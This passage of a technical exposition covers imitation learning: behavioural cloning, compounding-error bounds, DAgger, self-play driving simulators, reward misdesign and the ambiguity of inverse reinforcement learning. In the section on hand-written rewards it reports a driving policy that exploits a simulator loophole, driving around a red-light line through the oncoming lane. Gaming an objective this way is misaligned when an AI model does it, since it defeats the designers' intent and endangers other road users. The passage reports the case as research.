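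### The training loss and a short history

In the most common version, the computer searches a set of candidate policies for the one that minimises

Σ log(1/π(a | s)).

The sum runs over every recorded state s and action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the candidate assigns to the recorded action. This is the *logarithmic loss*, or log loss. In the untidy record of ten trips, the driver took the toll link from B twice and the free lane once. A candidate that assigns the link a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 2.08 on these three choices, and one that assigns it 0.9 has a loss of 2.51. The loss is lowest, at 1.91, when the probability is two thirds, the share of these choices in which she took the link. So if each state has its own entry, log-loss cloning gives the same policy as the counting rule from the first section.

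Older analyses use a cruder loss, the share of recorded steps at which the clone picks a different action from the expert. At B, the clone minimises this loss by always taking the link, which is wrong a third of the time.

Cloning is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In 1988, ten years before Russell posed the inverse problem, Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that mapped images of a road to a steering direction. Foster and colleagues list later uses in self-driving cars, robot control, navigation and video games, and call cloning the dominant way to learn from a fixed record. Language models also begin their training with cloning, by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case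 of cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Cloning also has an error guarantee that improves with data. If the candidate policies include the expert's own, the upper bound on the cloned policy's error rate in the states the expert visits falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories.

### How small errors compound

The classic objection to copying the expert's actions is that the cloned policy trains on states the expert visited but then has to act in states its own actions lead to. For example, if a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far to the left and the car ends up closer to the edge of the road than the expert ever drove, the policy's next prediction is less reliable, and a second error can carry the car further out.

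Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. A short derivation goes as follows. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, so that a trip of T steps costs at most T. Let e be the share of the expert's own steps at which the clone would choose a different action, and assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Now imagine that the clone and the expert set off from the same place and meet the same traffic. Their trips are identical until the first step at which they disagree. Along the expert's trip they disagree Te times on average, and the chance of at least one disagreement can't be higher than that average. After they part, the clone may do as badly as possible on every remaining step, which adds at most T. So

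extra cost ≤ (chance of parting) × (largest loss) ≤ Te × T = T²e.

If a clone disagrees with the expert on 1% of steps (e = 0.01) and a trip has 100 steps (T = 100), the bound is 100. That is also the most any trip can cost, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. If each wrong action cost one unit and had no further effect, the expected cost would be Te, or 1.

Actual losses can fall anywhere between those two figures. If a clone has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and loses every step from its first slip onwards, it loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average. Over a ten-step trip it loses about 0.53 steps on average, so making the trip ten times as long makes the loss about seventy times as large.

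Growth with T² does occur in some problems. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The program is given the correct earlier item in training but has to rely on its own output in use. According to Kääriäinen's formula, a 1% error rate in training leads to about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items.

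### Asking the expert again

DAgger removes the mismatch by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches. Early in training, the expert can also take some of the actions, because an untrained learner tends to reach states that a better one never would.

This changes the guarantee. Let e now be the error rate on the learner's own states, and u the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTe, plus a constant. If the expert can always get back on course at a cost of 2, uTe is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2 with the numbers above, compared with 100 for the earlier bound. If one wrong action can ruin the whole trip, u is close to T and the new bound is about as large as the earlier one.

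Ross, Gordon and Bagnell compared plain cloning with DAgger in a racing test. The learner drove a kart around a track floating in space, updating the steering five times a second with a linear function of a small image. Plain cloning didn't improve as the human expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each.

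In the Super Mario test, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations included no examples of getting free when right beside one. The gain was smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words letter by letter, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this test, the learner's earlier predictions made up only a small part of its next input, so errors were less likely to compound.

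A fixed record rules DAgger out, even for a learner with a simulator, because nobody is there to label the new states.

Access to an expert during training can replace a hand-written reward function. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system while a person sat at a steering wheel, ready to take over. Each takeover produced two actions for the same state, the one the system was about to take and the one the person took instead. The system learned to give the person's action a value of 1 and its own a value of −1. A standard reinforcement learning technique then spread these values to states where the person hadn't intervened. Li and colleagues used a simulator and a real unmanned ground vehicle, and report that the vehicle learned to drive within a practical training time.

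Every takeover happened in a state that the system's own driving had produced, where a fixed set of demonstrations has the least data. But a person must watch continuously, which Li and colleagues count among the main problems of such methods.

### When longer tasks cost nothing extra

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that it often overstates the problem.

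The weak step in the argument replaces the probability of departing from the expert's actions with Te, the average number of wrong actions per trip. If that average is one, the learner could take one wrong action on every trip, and the loss can reach 100. It could also take a hundred wrong actions on one trip in a hundred and none on the others, and the expected loss is then at most 1.

Log loss adds up over a trip, so minimising it amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole trajectories. Foster and colleagues prove that this directly limits the chance of any disagreement during a trip. That chance is the same on the expert's trips as on the clone's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. Training on the expert's states then carries no extra penalty. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the result is

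extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward a trip can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recorded trajectories. T does not appear.

Dependence on the trip length T can return through the other terms. To avoid this, the candidate policies must include the expert's own, and each must use the same rule at every step, as a neural network does when its weights stay the same throughout the trip. A separate rule for each step makes log|Π| grow with T. R must also stay the same however long the trip is, which suits a task with a single success or failure better than one with a reward at every step. The following table shows how the number of trajectories needed to keep the total loss below a fixed level grows.

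| Expert and candidate policies | Total reward has a fixed maximum | Up to 1 unit of reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent expert, one rule for all steps | no growth with T | T |
| Consistent expert, separate rule for each step | T | T² |
| Expert who varies, one rule for all steps | no growth with T | T² |

Most people belong in the bottom row. Variation in their actions increases the number of trajectories needed, even where that number doesn't grow with T. In the worst case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories.

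The number of trips needed also depends on the size of the candidate set. If the candidates are all possible tables for the traffic situation with twenty yes-or-no facts and two actions, and R = 1, the formula requires about 58 million trips to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. For a policy built from d features, the number is roughly proportional to d. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching feature expectations also does not depend on the number of states, but it requires the dynamics. So if a few features are enough to describe the policy itself, reward inference loses much of its data advantage.

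Foster and colleagues tested the theory on several tasks, including a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. In these two, the clone's shortfall didn't grow as the task became longer. It did grow in a task that required closing nested brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex policy. In every test the expert was a neural network and the clone had the same architecture, so the expert's policy was guaranteed to be among the candidate policies. There is no way to guarantee this when the expert is a human driver.

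They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidates, even a learner that can question the expert can't always do better. But they construct cases in which questions help a lot. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and her second corrects for whatever the first was. A cloner needs many trajectories to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn only the correction.

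### Where the guarantee fails

Rohatgi and colleagues found that when no candidate matches the expert, the error of log-loss cloning can grow in proportion to T, even if one of the candidates would have stayed close to the expert throughout. They prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem. A different kind of estimator avoids it but is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also show that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for one simple class of models.

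This probably explains part of the kart result. A linear function of a 25 by 19 image probably can't represent how a person steers, so more laps probably wouldn't have brought the clone to the expert's policy. The same mismatch occurs when a human expert reacts to things missing from the record.

Steering raises another difficulty because a steering angle can take any value. Foster and colleagues' argument relies on the clone matching the expert's action exactly most of the time, and a clone that chooses 3.01 degrees when the expert chose 3 has not matched it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a continuous policy and still almost never match it exactly.

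The small differences can then grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the expert is smooth and consistent, and disturbances die away both under the expert's control and when nobody acts. In the worst of these problems, the error of a clone with a similarly smooth policy grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T over T steps, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200.

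The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy is safe in that expert's system but amplifies disturbances in the other, and the record is too small for the learner to determine which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a problem, doing nothing performed worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end.

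This result applies to any method that learns from the demonstrations alone and returns a smooth policy of this kind, including inverse reinforcement learning that infers a reward without further contact with the environment. A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid this problem by rejecting every policy that would amplify disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable when nobody acts, demonstrations alone can be insufficient for any method, however complicated its policies. These are worst cases, though. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, but its clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

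Robot engineers already use two techniques, action chunking and exploratory data collection, that limit how quickly errors grow. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, under suitable conditions, each technique prevents exponential growth and doesn't require questioning the expert repeatedly.

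The first, *action chunking*, has the policy predict several actions at once and carry them out without looking at the state in between. This interrupts the feedback that makes errors compound. It works with ordinary recorded demonstrations, but the system must be stable on its own, like a robot arm whose low-level controller keeps pulling it towards the commanded position. A car isn't stable in this way, because if it points slightly off the road, it keeps drifting until somebody steers.

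The second technique adds random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording. The data then include her corrections in the directions where a clone's errors would otherwise grow. In tests on a simulated running robot, enough added noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly. The technique also applies to systems that are unstable on their own. However, it requires planning before the recording, so existing data such as hospital files or old driving logs offer the same benefit only if they happen to contain similar disturbances.

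The theory doesn't settle why chunking helps in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes an experiment that uses a variant of DAgger to test whether long chunks help mainly by reducing compounding errors. If so, their advantage should shrink once the learner has trained on the expert's corrections in states the learner itself reached.

### What an inferred reward can add

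Another argument for cloning is that a reward inferred from the demonstrations can't contain any information that the demonstrations don't. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* about language models, mostly ones trained on people's preferences between answers, but note that it also applies to demonstrations.

The case for copying the expert's actions rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. By this theorem, no computation on data can increase the information they contain about their source. A reward computed from the recorded demonstrations therefore contains at most as much information about the expert as the demonstrations do. The same is true of a policy computed from that reward. Either computation may lose some information, and practising in a simulator can't restore it because the simulator doesn't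 include the expert.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that learning a reward first sometimes makes no difference to the resulting policy. Their proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of functions, and that every optimisation is solved exactly. Under these assumptions, fitting a reward to preferences and then finding the best policy for it, with a bonus for randomness, gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, for any amount of data.

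For example, on the original map, the maximum entropy fit to the untidy record of ten trips produces the same policy everywhere as simple counting.

For a driver choosing between a toll lane and a free lane, copying her past choices and inferring a reward from them gave the same predictions until roadworks slowed the free lane. The reward-based prediction then depended on the extra travel time, which came from the map rather than her record, and on the assumption that she weighs minutes against tolls and would keep doing so at the same rate.

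Defenders of reward inference can therefore accept the inequality, because it limits what anyone can compute from the record alone, and they also use the dynamics and the assumption that the expert acts for a purpose. In the original record, the driver made all ten trips via A. Concluding that a toll is worth less than 10 minutes to her required knowing the travel times on roads she never took and assuming that she chose A because it was better for her. If she goes that way out of habit, the ten trips put no limit on the value of the toll.

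A learner that copies the expert's actions can also use the dynamics. For example, the learner described by Simchowitz and colleagues uses them to reject unstable policies, without inferring a reward. Some driving planners similarly combine cloned actions with other methods. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners handle long tasks better when they know the dynamics or can experiment in the environment without the expert. The dynamics are often easier to get than the expert's time. For example, other people's trips can supply travel times.

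The assumption that the driver acts with a purpose is harder to add to behavioral cloning than travel times are. It is used to predict what she would choose at B, where she never made a choice, from what she chose at home. It is also riskier, because anyone who drives the road can discover a wrong travel time, while a wrong theory of what she wants may fit every choice on record.

If neither input is available, the learner can still estimate some of the dynamics from the record, which shows where each action led. Cloning ignores this information. But the record covers only the actions the expert took, and the ten trips include none of the roads out of B. Without the assumption of purpose, a reward of 1 for every recorded action and 0 for all others fits the record perfectly. This reward only restates the cloned policy, so it also doesn't indicate which road to take from B.

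Reward models may still have one advantage, which is simplicity. Swamy and colleagues suggest that they help when checking an answer is easier than producing one. The learner then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies, and can choose among them with less data. In experiments on text summaries, they find more support for this explanation than for the others they tested. The explanation is consistent with the inequality, because the preference for simple rewards is an assumption that the researcher adds to the data.

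## The case for stating the goal directly

Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both start from what an expert did. In a third approach, which needs no expert, the designers write down the outcome they want as a reward function, build a simulator, and train a policy in it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

At junction B, a taxi company could choose the lane by arithmetic, because it knows what the toll costs and what it pays its driver per minute. If the toll equals nine minutes of the driver's pay, the car should take the free lane, which is only eight minutes slower. The company doesn't need the ten recorded trips or any theory about why the driver made them.

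People who favour this approach also criticise demonstrations themselves. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, points out that a recording of a traffic scene contains only one future, even when several actions would have been fine. A policy trained in a simulator can practise the recoveries that recordings rarely contain. It can also become better than any human driver, whereas a clone that reaches its training target only matches the person it copies.

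### Self-play on simulated roads

A driving simulator needs other road users and a way to control them. In *self-play*, the policy being trained controls them too, so the traffic improves along with the policy. Self-play had already produced very strong players of Go and other games.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied it to driving at Apple, with a simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world starts with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at random places on one of eight maps, and each has to reach random destinations. One small neural network controls them all. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

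The reward function rewards agents for reaching their goals and for staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. It penalises them for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or jerking too hard. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary randomly between agents. Each agent knows only its own weights, so it has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights, and a few who will drive against the traffic.

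A full training run uses no human driving data and covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax start from short recordings of real traffic. The policy beat the best earlier specialist on each benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five of these both avoidable and the policy's fault. They also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but that figure comes from simulated traffic made up of copies of the policy.

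### DriveZero

DriveZero first trains a policy called DriveRL in simulation, and then trains a second network to produce similar trajectories from camera images alone. DriveRL's reward is set by hand:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision | −1 |
| Leaving the road | −2 as a base, varying with speed |
| First arrival within 1.5 metres of the goal point | +0.5 |
| Each time step, for driving quality | up to 1/110 |

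The quality term multiplies six scores between 0 and 1, for staying in lane, following the centreline, keeping off the curb, comfort, time to collision and speed. If five are perfect and the sixth is 0.2, the step gets 20% of the maximum. Averaging the scores would give 87%, which would let a policy make up for one serious fault by doing well on everything else.

Training still uses logs of human driving. About 920,000 recorded nuPlan scenes supply the starting positions, the map and the surrounding traffic. The goal points come from places the recorded car reached later in the same scene, though the simulator moves about half of them to the centre of a nearby lane. The reward doesn't depend on how the human driver got there, but a goal point can still reflect some of the driver's decisions, such as which lane to end up in.

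In the nuPlan tests, the policy controlled only its own car. Other vehicles either repeated their recorded movements or followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap ahead. The policy averaged 93.11 with self-play and 93.01 without it, which is no real difference. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark's use of that formula for reactive traffic.

| nuPlan test set | Other traffic | Recorded human path | Gigaflow | DriveRL |
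|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replayed | 93.53 | not reported | 95.16 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 80.32 | 93.80 | 94.25 |
| Test14-hard | Replayed | 85.96 | not reported | 89.97 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 68.80 | not reported | 89.18 |
| Test14-random | Replayed | 94.03 | not reported | 94.50 |
| Test14-random | Reactive | 75.86 | not reported | 95.00 |

The large gaps in the reactive rows are weak evidence of human skill, because the simulator repeats the human's recorded path even when the surrounding cars behave differently than they did in the recording. A real driver would have responded to them. The replayed rows are a fairer comparison, and the lead there is between half a point and four points.

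On another benchmark, NAVSIM, DriveRL scores 95.8 and the human driver 94.8. The human scores higher on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable road, time to collision and comfort. DriveRL scores higher overall because it makes more progress, with 91.5 against 87.5. It is better than the human if the benchmark trades off progress and safety correctly, and the designers of a stated goal have to get that tradeoff right.

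One experiment on the camera-only planner bears directly on the blank at B. The planner scored 93.92 when Xiaomi's team trained it on recorded human trajectories, and slightly less, 93.61, when they used DriveRL's trajectories for the same scenes and goals. The score rose to 94.41 only when they added DriveRL's trajectories for other goals in those scenes. Driving logs don't show what a human driver would have done with a different goal. Most of the benefit of replacing the human expert seems to have come from being able to query DriveRL for those trajectories.

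*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the same advantage to make DAgger practical. A self-play policy labels the states that a camera-based learner visits, and the learner reaches a given driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than with reinforcement learning from images.

There is much less evidence from real roads. Xiaomi's team retrained DriveRL with self-play on the company's own logs, put it on a small fleet of vehicles, and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. Separate detection and mapping modules supplied DriveRL's inputs, so the test didn't involve the camera-only planner. The test shows that the policy can drive in dense traffic, but not how safely, because *DriveZero* doesn't report mileage, how often a safety driver took over, or a comparison with another planner.

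### Rewards written by hand

DriveRL's reward has no term for red lights. When Xiaomi's team added one in a separate experiment, the rate of red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan doesn't penalise running a red light. A team tuning its reward to nuPlan would therefore have removed the term.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen rewarded particular driving behaviours, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes, as well as results. These extra rewards speed up learning but can change which policy is best. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Gigaflow and DriveRL both reward keeping to the lane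 centre.

Knox and colleagues could calculate total rewards for nine of the papers. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in seven of the nine papers the car that crashed received a higher total reward.

They then asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better option. Suppose that parking earns 0, a completed trip earns 1 and a crash halfway costs c. If a share p of trips succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

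p − (1 − p)c = 0, or c = p/(1 − p).

So c is the number of completed trips that make up for one crash. With 10-kilometre trips, a penalty of 100 makes a crash about every 1,000 kilometres acceptable, and a standard of one per 500,000 kilometres needs a penalty of about 50,000. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would and still be acceptable. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.

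These papers are from 2020 or earlier, but DriveRL's reward doesn't do well on the same test. A perfect run of 110 steps (22 seconds) earns 1.5. A car that sits still in its lane with a full quality score earns 1, and one that crashes halfway gets about −0.5. Ignoring the discount, driving earns as much on average as sitting still even if a quarter of the runs end in a crash. DriveRL crashes far less often than that because it earns more by not crashing. The low crash penalty matters when the only way to make progress is risky.

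Designers keep the crash penalty low because an agent that has just started learning crashes constantly, and with a penalty of 50,000 it would quickly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the Gigaflow recipe to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 on CARLA benchmarks where Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. The reward explains only part of the gap. Their networks were also about a tenth of the size, had at most 630 years of simulated experience, and were not trained on CARLA's maps, while Gigaflow trained on altered versions of them.

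Some of the failures do come from the reward, though. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by one policy. Most happened because CARLA and their own simulator define a violation differently. In about 16%, the car exploited a loophole. The simulator marked a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane. Nobody had thought to forbid this, and a record of human driving would rarely, if ever, contain it.

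Abbeel and Ng had said that people often adjust rewards by trial and error, and all eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards had done this. So a "stated" goal often includes much unrecorded human judgement about what good driving looks like.

### Simulating the other drivers

Tomov, Lee and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional built a planner that uses a reward learned from human driving. They write in *TreeIRL* (2025) that realistic simulated road users can be as hard to design as the planner itself. A policy learns that it can stop abruptly without being hit if the simulated cars behind it always brake in time, and it learns to avoid slowing down at all if those cars replay recorded movements without reacting.

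Self-play avoids both faults, but it trains the policy in traffic made up of its own copies. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-play planners at intervals over 100 billion steps of training. Planners trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision among their own copies, but they were less reliable in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and more training did not close the gap. According to the paper, Gigaflow's randomly weighted rewards are an effective remedy because they produce more varied traffic.

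Self-play's success in games is a poor guide to how well it will work for driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of those successes are in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that driving probably isn't like that. In a two-player game of that kind, a strategy that holds up against the best opponent also holds up against weaker ones. But suppose two cars meet where parked vans leave room for only one. "The car going uphill waits" and "the car going downhill waits" work equally well, as long as both drivers follow the same rule. Copies of one policy could settle on either rule, but only one will work with the drivers who live on that street.

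*SPACeR* (2025) warns that reward-maximising policies may be unpredictable to people and unable to coordinate with them safely, and adds a reward for behaving like a model of human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a small amount of human driving for a similar purpose. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises one such method for tying the policy to the logs and preventing it from exploring beyond them. This is a real drawback, but self-play alone can't reveal which of two equally good conventions the local drivers use.

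### Asking people to compare outcomes

People who can't write down a reward, and can't drive well enough to demonstrate one, can often still say which of two trips was better. A common way to learn from such answers assumes that a person prefers trip A to trip B with probability

e^G(A) / (e^G(A) + e^G(B)),

where G is the total reward of a trip. This is the maximum entropy rule with only two routes to choose from, and a computer can fit the weights in the same way.

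Comparisons can cover situations that demonstrations can't. A driver who has never gone to B can still answer a question about it, such as "Would you rather spend 10 minutes and pay the toll, or spend 18 and not pay?" The answers needn't come from an expert either, since a passenger can compare two rides without knowing how to drive.

However, a fixed record doesn't supply these comparisons. Somebody has to produce pairs of trips, usually with a simulator or a partly trained policy, and somebody has to be available to compare them. Each choice in the record is a comparison of a sort, but the record shows only the chosen option. Details of the alternative, such as the free lane's travel time, have to come from elsewhere.

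Comparisons also work poorly for rare events. A car that crashes every 10,000 kilometres and one that crashes every 100,000 look the same in almost any pair of short clips. Knowing that someone prefers A also doesn't show how much better they think it is. To find out how much risk people accept, researchers have to ask them about gambles, such as the choice between parking and a trip that might end in a crash.

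Knox and colleagues also argue that there is no apparent way to check a learned reward, whether it comes from comparisons or demonstrations, without already knowing the true reward. As a partial check, they suggest running the same tests on learned rewards, such as whether a crash earns more than staying parked.

### Where a stated goal is enough

Go is the ideal case for stating the goal directly. The rules define a win, the simulator is the game itself, and a move that no human would expect does no harm. Few practical tasks are as convenient, but some come close, such as moving goods with robots in a warehouse that people don't enter. Demonstrations may still save training time on these tasks, but the designers don't need them to identify the goal.

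Stating the goal directly works less well for driving on public roads. Arriving and not crashing are easy to name, although their relative weight is not, and simulators are good enough to produce policies that do well on other people's benchmarks. The remaining difficulty is that other road users have to predict what the car will do. Sisask and colleagues' policy, which had no reward for stopping at stop signs, usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, it had nobody to give way to, so driving on did not count against it under the stated goal. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb would still have expected it to stop.

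## How much of the reward a finite record can settle

Designers who can't write down the whole goal can try to infer the missing parts from recordings of skilled people at work, but many different rewards fit any record. More recordings reduce part of this ambiguity because they reveal more of the expert's policy. The rest would remain even if we knew the whole policy, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

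### The feasible reward set

Suppose a driver comes to a junction. Turning right takes her to a hospital, turning left takes her to a park, and the trip ends when she arrives. She turns right on every recorded trip. A reward function for this trip has four numbers, one for each turn and one for each destination. Turning right is her best choice exactly when

right + hospital ≥ left + park.

"Likes turning right" (right = 1, everything else 0) satisfies this inequality. So does "likes reaching the hospital" (hospital = 1, everything else 0).

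The *feasible reward set* contains all reward functions under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. In a larger problem, Ng and Russell's condition gives one such inequality for every state and alternative action:

Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, other action).

Here Q(s, a) is the average total reward for taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy afterwards.

The set of feasible rewards never contains just one. A reward of zero everywhere is always feasible, because all policies then earn the same total and the expert's policy is as good as any other. Multiplying a feasible reward by ten gives another one. *Offline Inverse RL* mentions a feasible reward that is 0 for the expert's action and −1 for every other action, so it only encodes her policy.

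*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that generates the whole set:

r(s, a) = V(s) − (average V of the next state) − penalty(s, a).

Every feasible reward comes from choosing a number V(s) for each state and a penalty of zero or more for each action the expert never takes, and any such choice gives a feasible reward. V(s) is the value of the state under the expert's policy, and the penalty is the value she would lose by taking that action once. Setting all the numbers to zero gives the zero reward. Setting V to zero and every penalty to 1 gives the reward that copies the policy, with 0 for actions the expert takes and -1 for all others.

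If an expert always takes the same action in the same state, the formula leaves S values and S × (A − 1) penalties to choose, for S states and A actions. That is S × A free numbers, as many as a full table of rewards has. Complete knowledge of the expert's policy therefore rules out many tables but doesn't fix any single entry.

The formula also depends only on whether the expert ever takes an action, not on how often. If she turned left on one morning in a thousand and right on the others, the left turn would have to be exactly as good as the right.

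Researchers can shrink the set of possible rewards by allowing only certain kinds, such as weighted sums of a few features, but this restriction can be too tight. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* shows that if no weights separate the expert's actions from the alternatives, only the zero reward remains.

Restrictions can also make the set very sensitive to errors in the dynamics. Suppose that rewards may depend only on where the driver ends up. The roads are unreliable, so turning right gets her to the hospital 51% of the time and otherwise to the park, while turning left gives her even odds of reaching either. If she turns right, she prefers the hospital. But a researcher who estimates the 51% as 49% will conclude from the same turn that she prefers the park, and a few hundred trips aren't enough to tell those percentages apart. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse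 Reinforcement Learning* constructs a similar case in which the estimated set is wrong by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the error in the dynamics. If rewards may also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for turning right offsets the error, and the set changes only slightly.

### Leaving out the states she never reaches

The definition above asks for the expert's action in every state, and a record can't supply that. *Offline Inverse RL* replaces it with a weaker requirement. A reward is feasible if the expert's average total reward, measured from where her trips really begin, is as high as any policy could achieve:

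J(expert) = highest J of any policy.

J is the average total reward for a whole trip. Suppose there is another junction beyond the park. The old definition depends on what the driver would do there. The new one doesn't, because she never goes there and her total doesn't depend on it. The rewards beyond the park still matter, but only in that they can't be so high that turning left and then driving on in the best possible way would beat going to the hospital.

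The new set contains the whole of the old one, and usually more. The two are equal when the expert reaches every state.

*Offline Inverse RL* justifies the change by arguing that a planner using one of these rewards can earn the maximum by doing what the expert did in the states she reached, and that if it does so, it never enters the others. But under the zero reward, or any other reward with ties, the planner can also earn the maximum by acting quite differently. The argument also assumes that the car starts where the expert started and drives on the same roads. When a road closes, the car may have to go where she never went, as it did at junction B.

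### Roads that nobody has tried

To compare the expert's action with an alternative, the learner has to know where the alternative leads. *Offline Inverse RL* allows for data from both the expert and other people acting in the same environment, who needn't be good at the task. But if an action appears in neither record, its consequences stay unknown however many trips the records contain, and the paper proves that no algorithm can then recover the feasible set.

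The paper aims to learn two sets of rewards, one inside the feasible set and one around it. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the demonstrations whatever the untried actions lead to, while the outer set contains those that fit for at least one possible outcome of those actions. The paper proves that no tighter pair can be learned from the same data.

Suppose nobody has ever turned left at the driver's junction, and the road on the left could lead either to the park or round to the same hospital.

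| Reward (everything else is 0) | Fits if left leads to the park | Fits if left leads to the hospital | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn 1 | yes | yes | inner set |
| Hospital 1 | yes | yes, as a tie | inner set |
| Hospital 1, left turn 0.3 | yes, 1 against 0.3 | no, 1 against 1.3 | outer set only |
| Left turn 1 | no | no | neither |

The reward in the third row describes an ordinary motive. The driver prefers the left-hand road because it is quieter, but she wants to get to the hospital more. If left leads to the park, this could be her true reward, but a learner that doesn't know where left leads can't be sure the reward fits.

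### What the expert's record alone can prove

The third row is an example of a general problem, which *Offline Inverse RL* describes under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". If the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, then every reward in the inner set is at least as high for the expert's action as for any other action in that state.

An action nobody has tried might lead exactly where the expert's action leads. Everything afterwards would then be the same for both, so the expert's action could be optimal only if its immediate reward were at least as high. A reward in the inner set must make the expert's choice optimal wherever untried actions lead, so it must give her action at least as much immediate reward as any untried one.

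This restriction excludes every explanation in which the expert accepts something worse now to get something better later, such as paying a toll to arrive sooner or braking hard to avoid a crash. These are the cases in which a reward gives more information than the list of actions. *Offline Inverse RL* concludes that the restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning, with the same limitations.

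The result concerns what a researcher can prove from the record. The true reward is still in the outer set, and the researcher may pick a reward from that set that involves a sacrifice. But the researcher's assumptions then determine the choice, because other rewards fit the record equally well.

A little more data can remove the restriction. *Offline Inverse RL* shows that if an alternative action leads somewhere different from the expert's, and the learner knows where, the inner set includes rewards that are higher for the alternative. At the junction, a map showing that the left-hand road goes to the park moves the third reward into the inner set. Any driver can provide this information, because it is about the road. It is harder to get when trying the alternative is dangerous.

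### How many recordings it takes

The following symbols appear in the main results on how much data a learner needs.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S, A | number of states and number of actions |
| H | number of steps in a trip |
| ε | largest permitted error in the estimated set |
| δ | permitted chance of exceeding that error |
| Z | number of combinations of state, action and step that the second record's drivers can reach |
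| M | largest number of states they can reach at any one step |
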